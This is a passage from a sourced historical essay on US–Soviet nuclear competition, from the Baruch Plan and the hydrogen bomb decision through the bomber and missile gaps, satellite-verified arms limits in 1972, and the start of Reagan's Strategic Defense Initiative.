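Truman's "sacred trust" speech and Byrnes's manoeuvres all came after the decree, so they cannot explain it, but they did affect diplomacy. Stalin concluded that the Americans meant to frighten him and that any concession would invite more threats. He told a British journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves, and he rebuked his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for softness towards the West. Stalin was reasoning according to the deterrence model that Jervis described, even though he was the one the threats were supposed to impress. In November 1947 Molotov hinted in a speech that the Soviet Union already had the secret of the bomb, nearly two years before it had a bomb. Gordin thinks such claims were meant partly to discourage an American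 attack.

Truman's silence may have done as much harm as his speeches. A committee advising him had recommended telling Stalin plainly about the bomb before using it, but Truman did not, and the two governments had no substantive discussion of it between Hiroshima and June 1946. Holloway began his research sympathetic to the Danish physicist Niels Bohr's hope that early openness would lead to cooperation, but he gave up that view. He thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb in any case, though more frankness might have made the relationship less bitter. Stalin expected another great war in twenty or thirty years and was also spending heavily on rockets, radar and jets. That fits Rosato's argument that great powers compete whatever their leaders say.

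### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The one early attempt to stop the arms race started with a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as its chief technical adviser. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) recounts what happened to the report of March 1946, in which the committee proposed an international authority that would oversee all nuclear plants and own every uranium and thorium mine in the world, so that even countries that knew how to make a bomb would lack the ore.

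Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the scheme to the United Nations. Baruch added penalties for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Under his version, the United States would begin to scrap its own bombs only after the system was in place. On 14 June 1946 he told the delegates to choose "World Peace or World Destruction". Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed disarmament first and controls afterwards.

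Either order would have left one side exposed in the meantime. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and factories to foreign inspectors while the Americans kept the only bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have given up their bombs without verification that the Soviets were not building their own. The United States also tested atomic weapons in the Pacific that summer, with Soviet observers present.

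Holloway's Wilson Center paper *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on Stalin's files to show that the Soviet position shifted somewhat. In October 1946 a Soviet scientific adviser warned that the Soviet side looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Molotov then proposed permanent international inspection within the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto, and Stalin agreed within two days. Holloway reads this mainly as tactics. Stalin's crash programme was a year old, and he wanted to deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

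In December the UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but they went no further because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council. Oppenheimer called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". His own version, without Baruch's penalties, would have been easier to accept, and Summerscales reports some cautious Soviet interest in it. But it would still have required Stalin to stop his bomb programme, and it assumed that uranium was rare, which turned out to be false. The United Nations (1949) recorded that the commission's six permanent members were still consulting one another on 24 October 1949, two months after the Soviet test.

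### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September 1949, and officials who had expected the American monopoly to last years longer looked for a way to restore the lead. They turned to the "super", or hydrogen bomb, in which an ordinary atomic explosion would set off fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear work, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an "all-out" effort.

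The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, reported on 30 October. Its members gave the weapon a better than even chance of working within five years if the country made a concerted effort. They wrote that once designers solved ignition, the bomb's power would have no upper limit, because deuterium was cheap and more could always be added. They expected it to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs and to devastate hundreds of square miles. None of them supported the crash programme, but in the same report they urged the Commission to study expanding its production of bomb material and to work harder on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

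The committee divided over what to do instead. Six members, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to promise never to build the super, which they thought might become "a weapon of genocide". In reply to the argument that the Soviets might build it anyway, they wrote that an American programme would not deter them, and that if the Soviets used a super, the United States could retaliate to comparable effect with its large stock of atomic bombs. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the president to invite other countries to renounce the weapon too. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because a country developing the bomb would have to test it and others would probably detect the test.

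In a memorandum published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* (1949), the Commission told Truman that it could not finally resolve the question itself. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official who worked on the question, later wrote that Truman asked whether the Russians could do it and, when told they could, said there was no choice. Truman was asking about Soviet ability, as British politicians had asked about German shipyards, and nobody in Washington knew what the Soviets were actually doing.

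*Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, by the Soviet weapons physicist German Goncharov, traces Soviet interest in a hydrogen bomb to spies' reports in 1945 and a London newspaper story that October about a possible superbomb. Zeldovich led a small theoretical team from June 1946. In March 1948 Fuchs handed over a detailed American design, and Stalin had a translation by 20 April. In June the Soviet government ordered a feasibility study and set up a second team, which included the young physicist Andrei Sakharov. Each government was preparing to match a programme that the other had barely begun. According to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, Soviet leaders took Fuchs's papers as proof of an intensive American effort. There was no such effort in 1948, and American advisers were still debating whether to begin one eighteen months later.

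Truman's announcement had a clear effect on the Soviet program. Soviet physicists had recommended going ahead at a conference in the summer of 1949, but Beria, busy with the first atomic test, had not acted. According to Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates*, Beria's committee took up the hydrogen bomb within four days of Truman's order. On 26 February 1950 the Soviet government approved a bomb of one megaton, equal to a million tons of TNT, with a first trial in 1952. Holloway reports that Beria told Stalin in his covering letter that the enemy was going to have a powerful new weapon, so the Soviet Union needed one too.

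This is much better evidence than anything from 1909, because a Soviet official gave the American president's announcement as his reason in a private paper. But it is evidence only that the announcement sped up an existing project. After the atomic test, Beria would probably have turned to the hydrogen bomb within a year or two anyway. He was also responding to an order to build a weapon, which alarmed him more than any claim of superiority.

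The United States exploded its first hydrogen device on 1 November 1952, yielding about ten megatons. The Soviets tested theirs on 12 August 1953. It yielded only about 400 kilotons, but an aircraft could have dropped it. In March 1954 a 15-megaton American test convinced Soviet physicists that a much better design existed, and they found it within weeks. They tested a 1.6-megaton bomb of that kind in November 1955. The American test thus contributed more to this second Soviet advance than American statements did.

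### Would restraint have worked?

Sakharov designed much of the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became the country's best-known dissident. In his memoirs he argued that Stalin and Beria already understood what the weapon could do and would have kept developing it whatever the Americans did. He thought they would have read American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness.

Sakharov's view carries weight because he had no reason by then to flatter either government. But he was a junior theorist in 1950 and was inferring what Stalin would have thought. Roald Sagdeev, who reviewed the memoirs, described the early Sakharov as unquestioningly devoted to national security, so he may also have been recalling the mood of his own laboratory. The record from Moscow generally supports him, since Stalin had treated the Baruch Plan as a manoeuvre and Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb was under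 way before Truman spoke.

Even if Sakharov was right, restraint might have done the United States little harm. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the overruled advisers were basically right. The United States had far more atomic bombs than the Soviet Union, and in 1952 it tested an ordinary fission bomb of several hundred kilotons, about as powerful as the first Soviet hydrogen bomb. It could therefore have waited to see what the Soviets did and still been able to respond.

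Others believe that Washington missed a chance to ban tests. Fermi and Rabi's pledge needed no foreign inspectors, the sticking point in 1946, and American aircraft had just shown that they could detect a Soviet explosion. In 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had led American wartime science, urged the government to postpone the first hydrogen test and seek an agreement. Stalin was still alive when the test took place that November, so Sakharov's objection applied, but Stalin died four months later. His successors were more willing to consider the danger. Nikita Khrushchev said that he could not sleep after his first briefing on nuclear weapons, and in March 1954 Kurchatov and other leading scientists warned the leadership that a war with such bombs could end life on earth. A ban on further tests might have interested the new leaders, but by then the Americans had shown that a hydrogen bomb worked,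 and the Soviets would not accept being permanently behind.

Sakharov later campaigned for a halt to testing. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop all nuclear tests except those underground, a limit each could check from outside the others' territory. The agreement did not stop them from building more bombs.

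## The bomber gap and the missile gap, 1955 to 1962

By 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs, and each needed a way to deliver them across the world. Over the next six years many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead, first in long-range bombers and then in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the other country in about half an hour. Politicians and newspapers called these leads the "bomber gap" and the "missile gap", but neither existed. In 1958 American analysts thought the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs at some point in 1961, but in mid-1961 the Soviets had four launchers.

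### The bomber gap

On 13 July 1955, American air attachés at an air show in Moscow watched new jet bombers, which the Americans called Bisons, fly over in groups of ten, nine and nine. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many as they had shown. In 1956 the intelligence agencies forecast that within four or five years the Soviet Union could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States.

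The Soviets may have flown the same aircraft past more than once. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* records that analysts later blamed the scare on a Soviet deception at the air show, and the historian Timothy Naftali described the trick as fact at the panel transcribed in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. But the journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, writes that nobody has ever confirmed the story.

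Kaplan thinks the air show mattered less than the assumptions behind the forecast. The Air Force worked out the floor area of the Bison factory in Moscow, partly from wartime German photographs. It then calculated how many bombers the factory could make if it ran two shifts, grew steadily more efficient and had help from a second plant. American studies of likely targets suggested that the Soviets would need about 500 bombers to attack the United States, and analysts assumed they wanted that ability. The two figures agreed, so each seemed to confirm the other.

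A group of CIA economists under Edward Proctor found the Air Force's mistake by reading the numbers on the bombers' tails. The numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29, so the factory was making Bisons in batches of five rather than the ten the Air Force had assumed. The Soviets built fewer than a hundred Bisons in all.

By then the scare had affected spending. In 1956 Congress voted the Air Force roughly $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested, and the United States eventually built almost 750 of its new B-52 bombers. The Air Force had ordered B-52s before the air show, so the scare enlarged an existing programme.

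### Khrushchev's boasts

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet government announced that it had tested an ICBM (TASS, *Announcement of Soviet ICBM Test*, 1957). On 4 October a rocket of the same type launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Both achievements were real, and the United States had not yet matched either.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, soon claimed much more. That November he told an American reporter that nobody could stop Soviet missiles, and he offered doubters a "peaceful rocket contest", according to Time's *Shooting Match*. A year later he announced that production of ICBMs "has been set up successfully", according to the CIA's *Recent Soviet Statements on ICBM Capability* (1959), which also reports that a Soviet delegate in Geneva told Americans at an informal dinner that the missiles were already in mass production. Khrushchev claimed mass production on 5 February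 1959. He also said that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The CIA's *Soviet Propaganda Treatment of USSR's Strategic Rocket Capability* (1959) noted that, throughout, Soviet officials published no technical details that would have let anyone check these claims.

The missile behind these boasts, which the Americans called the SS-6, was a poor weapon. It was reliable, and the Soviets went on using it to launch spacecraft, but its extremely cold fuel could not stay in the tanks for long, and each launch site needed a huge amount of equipment. American analysts later concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better design.

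Boasting appealed to Khrushchev because he was behind. He faced a large American bomber force, and Naftali says he feared Washington would take advantage if it knew how weak he was. Bluffing was also much cheaper than building weapons. After visiting the United States in 1959, Khrushchev decided to shift money from the armed forces to consumer goods, and Naftali describes Politburo discussions from that period about collapsing apartment balconies. Khrushchev put what military money he could into future missiles and cut conventional forces, so he had to hide his weakness until the missiles were ready.

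A similar bluff may have worked in 1956. During the Suez crisis the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, hinted that missiles might strike Britain, although the Soviets had not yet tested one that could reach it. In the NSA's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, a former analyst recalls a British intelligence officer telling him years later that two of four air squadrons had gone home because of the threat. This recollection is secondhand, but it suggests why missile threats looked useful to Moscow.

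When Khrushchev's son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev replied that the number of missiles mattered less than what the Americans believed, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. He may have been able to check what they believed. The historian John Prados told an audience at the Kennedy Library that Moscow had recruited an American colonel, William Whalen, who had access to the secret American estimates.

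### What American intelligence expected

The table compares four of the estimates that the agencies issued between 1957 and 1961 with the number of launchers that later analysis found, as given by Bird and Bird. They come from the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) and the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* and *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

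| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs expected | Soviet launchers in place |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 100 by mid-1960 and 500 by mid-1962, at the latest | 4 in mid-1960, 38 in mid-1962 |
| August 1958 | 100 during 1960, 500 during 1961 or 1962 | 4 in mid-1960, 4 in mid-1961, 38 in mid-1962 |
| 1959 (adopted February 1960) | 35 in mid-1960, 140–200 in mid-1961, 250–350 in mid-1962 | 4 in mid-1960, 4 in mid-1961, 38 in mid-1962 |
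| September 1961 | 10–25 at the time, 75–125 in mid-1963 | 4 in mid-1961, 91 in mid-1963 |

The first two estimates described what the Soviets could do if they tried. According to a footnote in the 1958 estimate, its figures of 100 and 500 missiles were arbitrary measures of Soviet capacity, not predictions. Capacity was easy to mistake for a prediction, as it had been with McKenna's 1909 forecasts of German battleships.

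Kaplan says there was no solid evidence for the figure of 500. In his account, when the bomber forecast collapsed after Sputnik, Air Force analysts kept the number and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs". Everyone could then go on believing that the Soviet Union wanted a large force to attack the United States and had merely chosen a different weapon.

### Why the estimates were wrong

Secrecy was the basic difficulty. Foreigners could not travel in most of the Soviet Union, and the CIA had no well-placed spy in the missile programme for most of the 1950s. No American had seen a Soviet ICBM. Analysts worked out its size, weight and accuracy from radar tracking and intercepted radio signals during test flights, but they could learn little from these about how many missiles the factories were making.

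Soviet secrecy left gaps in the intelligence, and Khrushchev's claims filled some of them. In June 1959 Proctor and a colleague, Roland Inlow, wrote a paper on the Soviet statements in which they accepted as fact that mass production had begun. The paper is unusually direct evidence that a leader's boast changed an intelligence judgement. The estimates had already peaked by then, however, so the boasts helped to keep them high but did not produce them.

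Analysts also kept estimating what the Soviets could build. The Air Force measured missile factories as it had measured the Bison plant, and again assumed growing efficiency and extra production lines. The 1959 estimate also relied partly on a calculation of how many missiles Soviet planners would need to attack American bases. If the planners did not intend such an attack, the calculation was no guide to what they would build.

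The small number of Soviet missile tests was evidence against a rapid build-up. By the summer of 1958 the Soviets had tested only six ICBMs and had then paused. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas ICBM, heard the low figure and concluded that the CIA must be missing tests. An American missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready, so a total of six was inconsistent with a forecast of 100 Soviet missiles within a year or two. Lanphier was right about the inconsistency, but the error was in the forecast.

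Analysts struggled to decide how long to wait for missing evidence. In August 1959 a panel of outside experts told the CIA that the Soviet programme was "deliberate" and not a crash effort, mainly because there had been fewer tests than the panel expected. Inlow later worked out that deploying 500 missiles on the forecast schedule would have needed up to half a million construction workers, but nobody had seen any sign of them.

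The Air Force had the most to gain from a high estimate, because a large Soviet force justified a large American one. It dissented from the 1959 estimate, forecasting 640 Soviet missiles on launchers by mid-1963 against the other agencies' 350 to 450. The Air Force's intelligence chief insisted that the Soviets were seeking "decisive military superiority", which they could use to force their will on the United States or to destroy it as a world power. Officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and missiles, even gave briefings arguing that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

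The Army and Navy gave the lowest forecasts and came closest to the truth, but many officials ignored them because the two services competed with the Air Force for money. The Navy also had less credibility because its head of intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb.

Self-interest explains the differences between the agencies better than it explains the error they shared. The CIA had no missiles to buy, yet the forecast it supported for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. Kaplan blames the nearly universal assumption that Moscow wanted to be able to disarm the United States in a surprise attack. Analysts were slow to accept lower numbers because they would have called that assumption into question. Naftali says Russian records opened since the Cold War show that Moscow instead feared an American attack.

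### The gap in American politics

In November 1957 a committee of outside experts under Rowan Gaither gave Eisenhower a secret report on defence. The committee warned that the Soviets might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground, and it proposed raising the planned American ICBM force from 80 to 600. Eisenhower did not publish the report or adopt most of its proposals, but the press soon obtained its main points.

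Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former Secretary of the Air Force, campaigned for its release. Lanphier, his former assistant, told him that the CIA was undercounting Soviet tests, and in August 1958 Symington took the complaint to Eisenhower. The president had already asked his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had become of the bomber gap. Goodpaster reported that the supposed gap had rested on false assumptions about factories, so Eisenhower felt safe resisting the new alarm. But he could not tell Symington about his best source, the U-2 spy plane, which had been flying secretly over the Soviet Union since 1956.

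The government's figures made the gap look real. In 1957 the United States planned to have only 65 Atlas missiles ready by 1961. When officials lowered their forecast of Soviet missiles in January 1960, Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates explained that analysts now looked at what the Soviets intended to do instead of what they could do. Senators suspected a trick, and Senate Democratic leader Lyndon Johnson called in CIA director Allen Dulles to explain why "the yardstick" had changed.

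John F. Kennedy, then a senator, had taken up the issue in 1958, when he accused the administration of losing "the satellite missile race" through complacency and budget cuts. He argued that if the country had to err, it should err on the side of security. Dulles briefed him on 23 July 1960, after Kennedy had won the Democratic nomination. Kennedy asked how the country stood in the missile race, and Dulles, by his own account, replied that the Defense Department was the right authority to ask. Kennedy continued to use the issue in his campaign. Military officers also briefed him, including some from Strategic Air Command, whose staff thought even the Air Force's estimates were too low.

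Kennedy probably did not know by then that there was no gap, although some writers believe that he did and misled the voters. On 1 August 1960, nine days after Dulles's briefing, the agencies issued a new estimate in which the CIA's preferred forecast was 400 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963. The Air Force forecast 700 and the Army and Navy 200. Dulles could hardly have told Kennedy that there was no gap when the CIA itself still believed in one. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, similarly thinks that Kennedy could legitimately take the Air Force's side while so much of Siberia was unexplored. But Kennedy must have known that the experts disagreed, and he told voters there was a gap with more confidence than the evidence allowed.

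Soon after Kennedy took office, his Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap. McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, recalled in a WGBH interview that they had found the idea "a hundred and 80 degrees off", and that the White House was at first very embarrassed. On a later White House tape, McNamara calls the gap a myth created by emotional but patriotic people in the Pentagon, and Kennedy jokes that he was one of the patriotic and misguided men who had spread it.

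### How aircraft and satellites ended the scare

The U-2 photographed the Soviet ICBM test site at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan, in August 1957. Its cameras were excellent, but U-2s flew over the Soviet Union only 24 times, and Eisenhower stopped the flights for 16 months because they angered Moscow and might spoil arms talks. Large areas where missiles might be hidden remained unseen.

In April 1960 an interagency group of analysts reviewed every suspected Soviet launch site and found only one that was operational, the test site. The Air Force replied that the Soviets might have others in places nobody had photographed. On 1 May Francis Gary Powers took off in a U-2 to look at several of the suspected sites, including Plesetsk in northern Russia. The Soviets shot him down, and the U-2 flights over their territory ended.

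A satellite called Corona replaced the U-2 that August. Its first successful mission photographed more of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together, though in much less detail. The pictures improved over the next year and showed that site after site was empty or barely begun. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and British intelligence, said that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev's ICBM force hardly existed. He also warned that the Soviets would eventually have many missiles, because they could direct the whole economy to the task.

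In June 1961 US intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets would have 50 to 100 ICBMs that summer. In September they cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and Joseph Alsop, the columnist who had done most to publicise the gap, reported the reduction four days later. The Air Force still estimated about 50, but its dissent no longer had much influence because the other agencies now had good coverage of more than half of the areas where the Soviets were likely to put ICBMs.

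### From the gap to 1,000 Minuteman missiles

American missile orders did not fall when forecasts of Soviet missile numbers fell. Eisenhower's last budget, of January 1961, planned for about 540 Minuteman missiles, new ICBMs that crews could launch within minutes. Kennedy's administration kept raising the number, and the force eventually settled at 1,000. The planned fleet of submarines carrying Polaris nuclear missiles rose from 19 to 41.

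Kennedy's officials ordered the extra missiles without believing that the Soviets were ahead. They made their first changes in March 1961, a few weeks after McNamara told reporters there was no missile gap. They replaced 90 planned mobile Minutemen with 150 in fixed silos and doubled the capacity to produce Minutemen. They made the larger increases after September 1961, and by then they knew how few launchers the Soviets had.

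McNamara explained the American missile buildup in *Mutual Deterrence*, a 1967 speech. In 1961 he knew that the Soviets had few missiles and had no evidence that they planned to build many more, but they had the capacity to do so. He said a cautious planner had to prepare for the worst plausible case, so the United States built heavily as insurance. With better information about Soviet plans, he said, it would not have needed so large an arsenal. The Air Force had used much the same logic in 1957.

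Domestic politics pushed the same way. According to Gresham, a popular military writer whose account is garbled in places, General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, was pressing for 10,000 Minutemen, ten times the number finally built. The journalist David Halberstam later reported that when White House advisers argued for fewer missiles, McNamara agreed with their reasoning but said that 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress without being murdered. If Halberstam was right, the Pentagon had settled on a number it could defend to legislators who had spent three years hearing that the country was behind. Kennedy had been among those telling them so, which made it harder for him to ask for less.

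The gap therefore better explains why Kennedy could not cut Eisenhower's programme than why he nearly doubled it. Comparing the two programmes may also understate the gap's effect, because Eisenhower's plan had grown several times over since 1957 under pressure from Sputnik and the Gaither report. But even without a scare the United States would probably have bought a good many Minutemen, because they were safer and quicker to launch than the liquid-fuelled Atlas and could survive an attack in their silos. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an Air Force-funded research institute, had argued in 1959 that the United States needed enough weapons to strike back after a surprise attack, whether or not it had as many missiles as the Soviets.

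This argument, the contracts and the Air Force's case for more missiles all survived the discovery that the Soviets had very few. The government retired the Atlas and the first version of another ICBM, the Titan, by 1965, but only because Minutemen were replacing them. In 1967 Johnson, by then president, told a gathering that satellites had shown how far off the old guesses were, and said, "We were building things we didn't need to build."

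### The Gilpatric speech, Cuba and the Soviet build-up

In the autumn of 1961 the Kennedy administration decided to tell the world that the United States was ahead. Khrushchev was threatening to force the Western powers out of West Berlin, and his threats depended on the belief that he had a large missile force. According to the military history website Weapons and Warfare, American officials worried that the news would seem threatening and set off a Soviet effort to catch up.

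Gilpatric gave the speech on 21 October at a meeting of business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia. Time's *Our Real Strength* reports that the State Department and Kennedy had approved it. According to Realtime1960s' *Kennedy Spokesman*, he said that the Iron Curtain was not so impenetrable that Americans had to accept "the Kremlin boasts" at face value. He said any enemy move that brought American nuclear forces into play would be "an act of self-destruction", and that the United States could do at least as much damage after absorbing a Soviet attack as the Soviets could do by striking first. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), he said the speech was meant for Moscow, because of Berlin, and for the NATO allies.

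Gilpatric's claim of superiority was true and was meant to deter. It may have helped over Berlin. Khrushchev had dropped his deadline for a settlement a few days before the speech, so the speech cannot have caused that retreat, but he did not set another deadline. Rodion Malinovsky, the Soviet defence minister, replied within two days that the threat did not frighten his country.

Seven months later Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. According to the American estimate of September 1961, the Soviets had few ICBMs but 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, aimed mostly at Europe. Missiles of that kind could hit American cities from Cuba, so the move made military sense. Khrushchev planned to send 40 launchers, which would have roughly doubled the number of Soviet land-based launchers able to strike the United States.

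Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba, which American-backed exiles had invaded in April 1961, and he resented the American missiles in Turkey. In his memoirs he mentioned both the defence of Cuba and the balance of power. His weakness predated Gilpatric's speech and would have given him a reason to look for a quick remedy anyway. But for four years he had used a bluff in place of missiles, and after October 1961 it no longer worked. The speech probably made the Cuban gamble more attractive, though the evidence is mainly the timing and the logic of Khrushchev's position.

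Gilpatric's speech probably mattered less to the large Soviet build-up that followed. The Soviets were already testing two better ICBMs when he gave it, and months earlier Penkovsky had described a national effort to produce missiles. Their defeat in Cuba in October 1962 gave them a stronger reason to continue. Afterwards the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov warned an American negotiator that the Soviet Union would never let this happen again. The Minuteman programme, which anyone could read about in American newspapers, gave the Soviets another reason.

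American analysts overestimated the growth of the Soviet missile force in the 1950s and underestimated it in the 1960s. In March 1963 they saw no sign that Moscow was trying even to match American numbers, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963). The Soviets had about 200 operational ICBM launchers in 1964. By October 1972 they had 1,527, according to a declassified estimate posted by The Black Vault, compared with 1,054 American ones. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* says that analysts in the 1960s had failed to see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American force.

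The result was close to a spiral. Khrushchev's boasts helped frighten the United States into building missiles that it later decided it had not needed, and the Soviets then built more than a thousand of their own. In his 1967 speech, McNamara said this kind of "action-reaction" drives an arms race. However, the Soviets were responding mostly to American missiles and to their humiliation in Cuba. American rhetoric mattered mainly at the start, when politicians who had warned of a gap could not easily stop paying to close it.

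### Satellites and the limits of 1972

Corona satellite photographs ended the false alarm over a missile gap by showing that the feared Soviet missiles did not exist. Better satellites later made it possible to limit existing missiles. The Soviet Union at first demanded a ban on foreign satellites photographing its territory, but it dropped the demand in 1963, by which time it had its own spy satellites.

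In May 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, and an Interim Agreement that froze the number of ICBM launchers on each side for five years. Earlier efforts to control nuclear weapons had stalled over inspection, which the Soviets feared would expose their weaknesses and open the country to spies. The Interim Agreement required no inspectors. Each side would check the other by "national technical means", chiefly satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately conceal its launchers from them.

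The negotiators chose launchers because satellites could count them. A silo was large, stayed in one place and took many months to build, none of which is true of an AI model. Missiles in storage were harder to find, and a photograph of a silo could not show how many warheads the missile inside carried. The Interim Agreement did not limit warheads, and in the following years both countries fitted many of their missiles with several warheads each.

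## Missile defence from Reagan's 1983 speech to the Golden Dome

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 left the United States and the Soviet Union almost undefended against each other's missiles. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan promised a defence that would make nuclear weapons useless. Nobody has built it, but Soviet engineers proposed a weapon to counter it, and Russia put that weapon into service in 2019. American leaders now cite weapons of that kind as a reason to build a new shield.

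### How a shield can help an attacker

A country deters a nuclear attack by being able to strike back after suffering one. Suppose two countries have 2,000 warheads each, and one of them has a shield that can stop 200. If the other country attacks with all 2,000, the shield stops a tenth of them and makes little difference. But if the country with the shield attacks first and destroys all but 200 of its rival's warheads, the shield might stop all the survivors. A modest defence therefore helps a country more when it attacks first than when it is attacked, and its rival cannot be sure which it expects to happen.

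Pavel Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* quotes an American intelligence estimate from the early 1980s. The agencies judged that Moscow would have little confidence in its defences against a full American attack, but would value them much more against American retaliation weakened by a Soviet first strike.

The simplest way to overcome a missile defence is to add warheads. In the 1960s the United States developed missiles with several warheads, partly to get past the defences the Soviets were building around Moscow. In his 1967 speech McNamara argued that the Soviets would respond to a heavy American defence in the same way, by adding enough missiles to cancel it out.

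The ABM Treaty forbade the United States and the Soviet Union to defend their whole territory. Each could protect two sites, with no more than 100 interceptor missiles at each, until a 1974 protocol cut the limit to one site. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The United States defended a missile field in North Dakota but closed the site in 1976, after a few months of full operation. The treaty also banned developing or testing defences based in space, at sea, in the air or on mobile launchers. Either country could leave on six months' notice.

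Satellites could check compliance with most of the treaty's limits. Its drafters paid particular attention to large radars because they take years to build, so seeing one under construction would give early warning that a country was preparing a national defence. In 1983 American satellites found one being built near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. The Soviet government denied the violation for six years before admitting it.

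### Reagan's promise and what it bought

Reagan spent most of his televised speech of 23 March 1983 arguing for a larger defence budget. Near the end he asked the scientists who had invented nuclear weapons to find a way of making them "impotent and obsolete". He said the work would probably take decades and that the United States sought no military superiority. But a country safe from nuclear missiles could threaten others with its own, so the promise implied a decisive advantage whether or not Reagan wanted one. He acknowledged that defences paired with offensive weapons "can be viewed as fostering an aggressive policy", and his speech caused the alarm he had warned of, as Grey's had in 1909.

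The United States was then modernising its offensive missiles and preparing to station others in Europe, from where they could reach Soviet territory at very short notice. Soviet leaders saw all this as one coordinated plan and immediately accused Washington of trying to take away their ability to retaliate.

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars", formally began in January 1984. Congress voted roughly $30 billion for it over the next decade, usually less than the administration requested. The money funded research into lasers on the ground and in orbit, particle beams and an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. The system would also have needed computers far better than any then available, which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was trying to develop in a separate programme begun the same year.

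In 1987 an American Physical Society panel reported that the candidate beam weapons needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider them for missile defence. It expected the government to need a decade or more of research to make an informed choice. Attention then moved to "Brilliant Pebbles", a plan for thousands of small satellites that would each find a missile and ram it. SDI had not deployed any weapons by 1993, when President Clinton's administration dropped the space weapons and renamed the office.

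Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, said in 1985 that the programme's defences would be worth deploying only if they could survive a direct attack and if adding to them cost less than the extra missiles needed to beat them.

American officials also justified SDI by describing a Soviet lead. In a 1985 booklet, the Defense and State departments said that more than 10,000 Soviet scientists and engineers were working on military lasers. The Soviets had a working missile defence around Moscow and a long record of laser research. But their main missile-defence laser project, Terra-3, had ended in 1978 because it could not destroy warheads, according to Podvig. When Americans visited the test site in Kazakhstan in 1989, they found lasers far too weak for missile defence. As with the Bison factory thirty years earlier, officials had seen real facilities and overestimated what they produced.

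### The slow Soviet start, 1983 to 1985

Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, worked from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. The papers are private records of Soviet decisions.

Soviet records show very little reaction to Reagan's speech at first. In August 1983 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty banning weapons in space and stopped its own tests of anti-satellite weapons, but both moves continued earlier Soviet diplomacy. Kataev noted the Military Industrial Commission's agenda for the third quarter of that year. The commission coordinated arms production, and none of its roughly twenty meetings dealt with anything connected to Reagan's plan.

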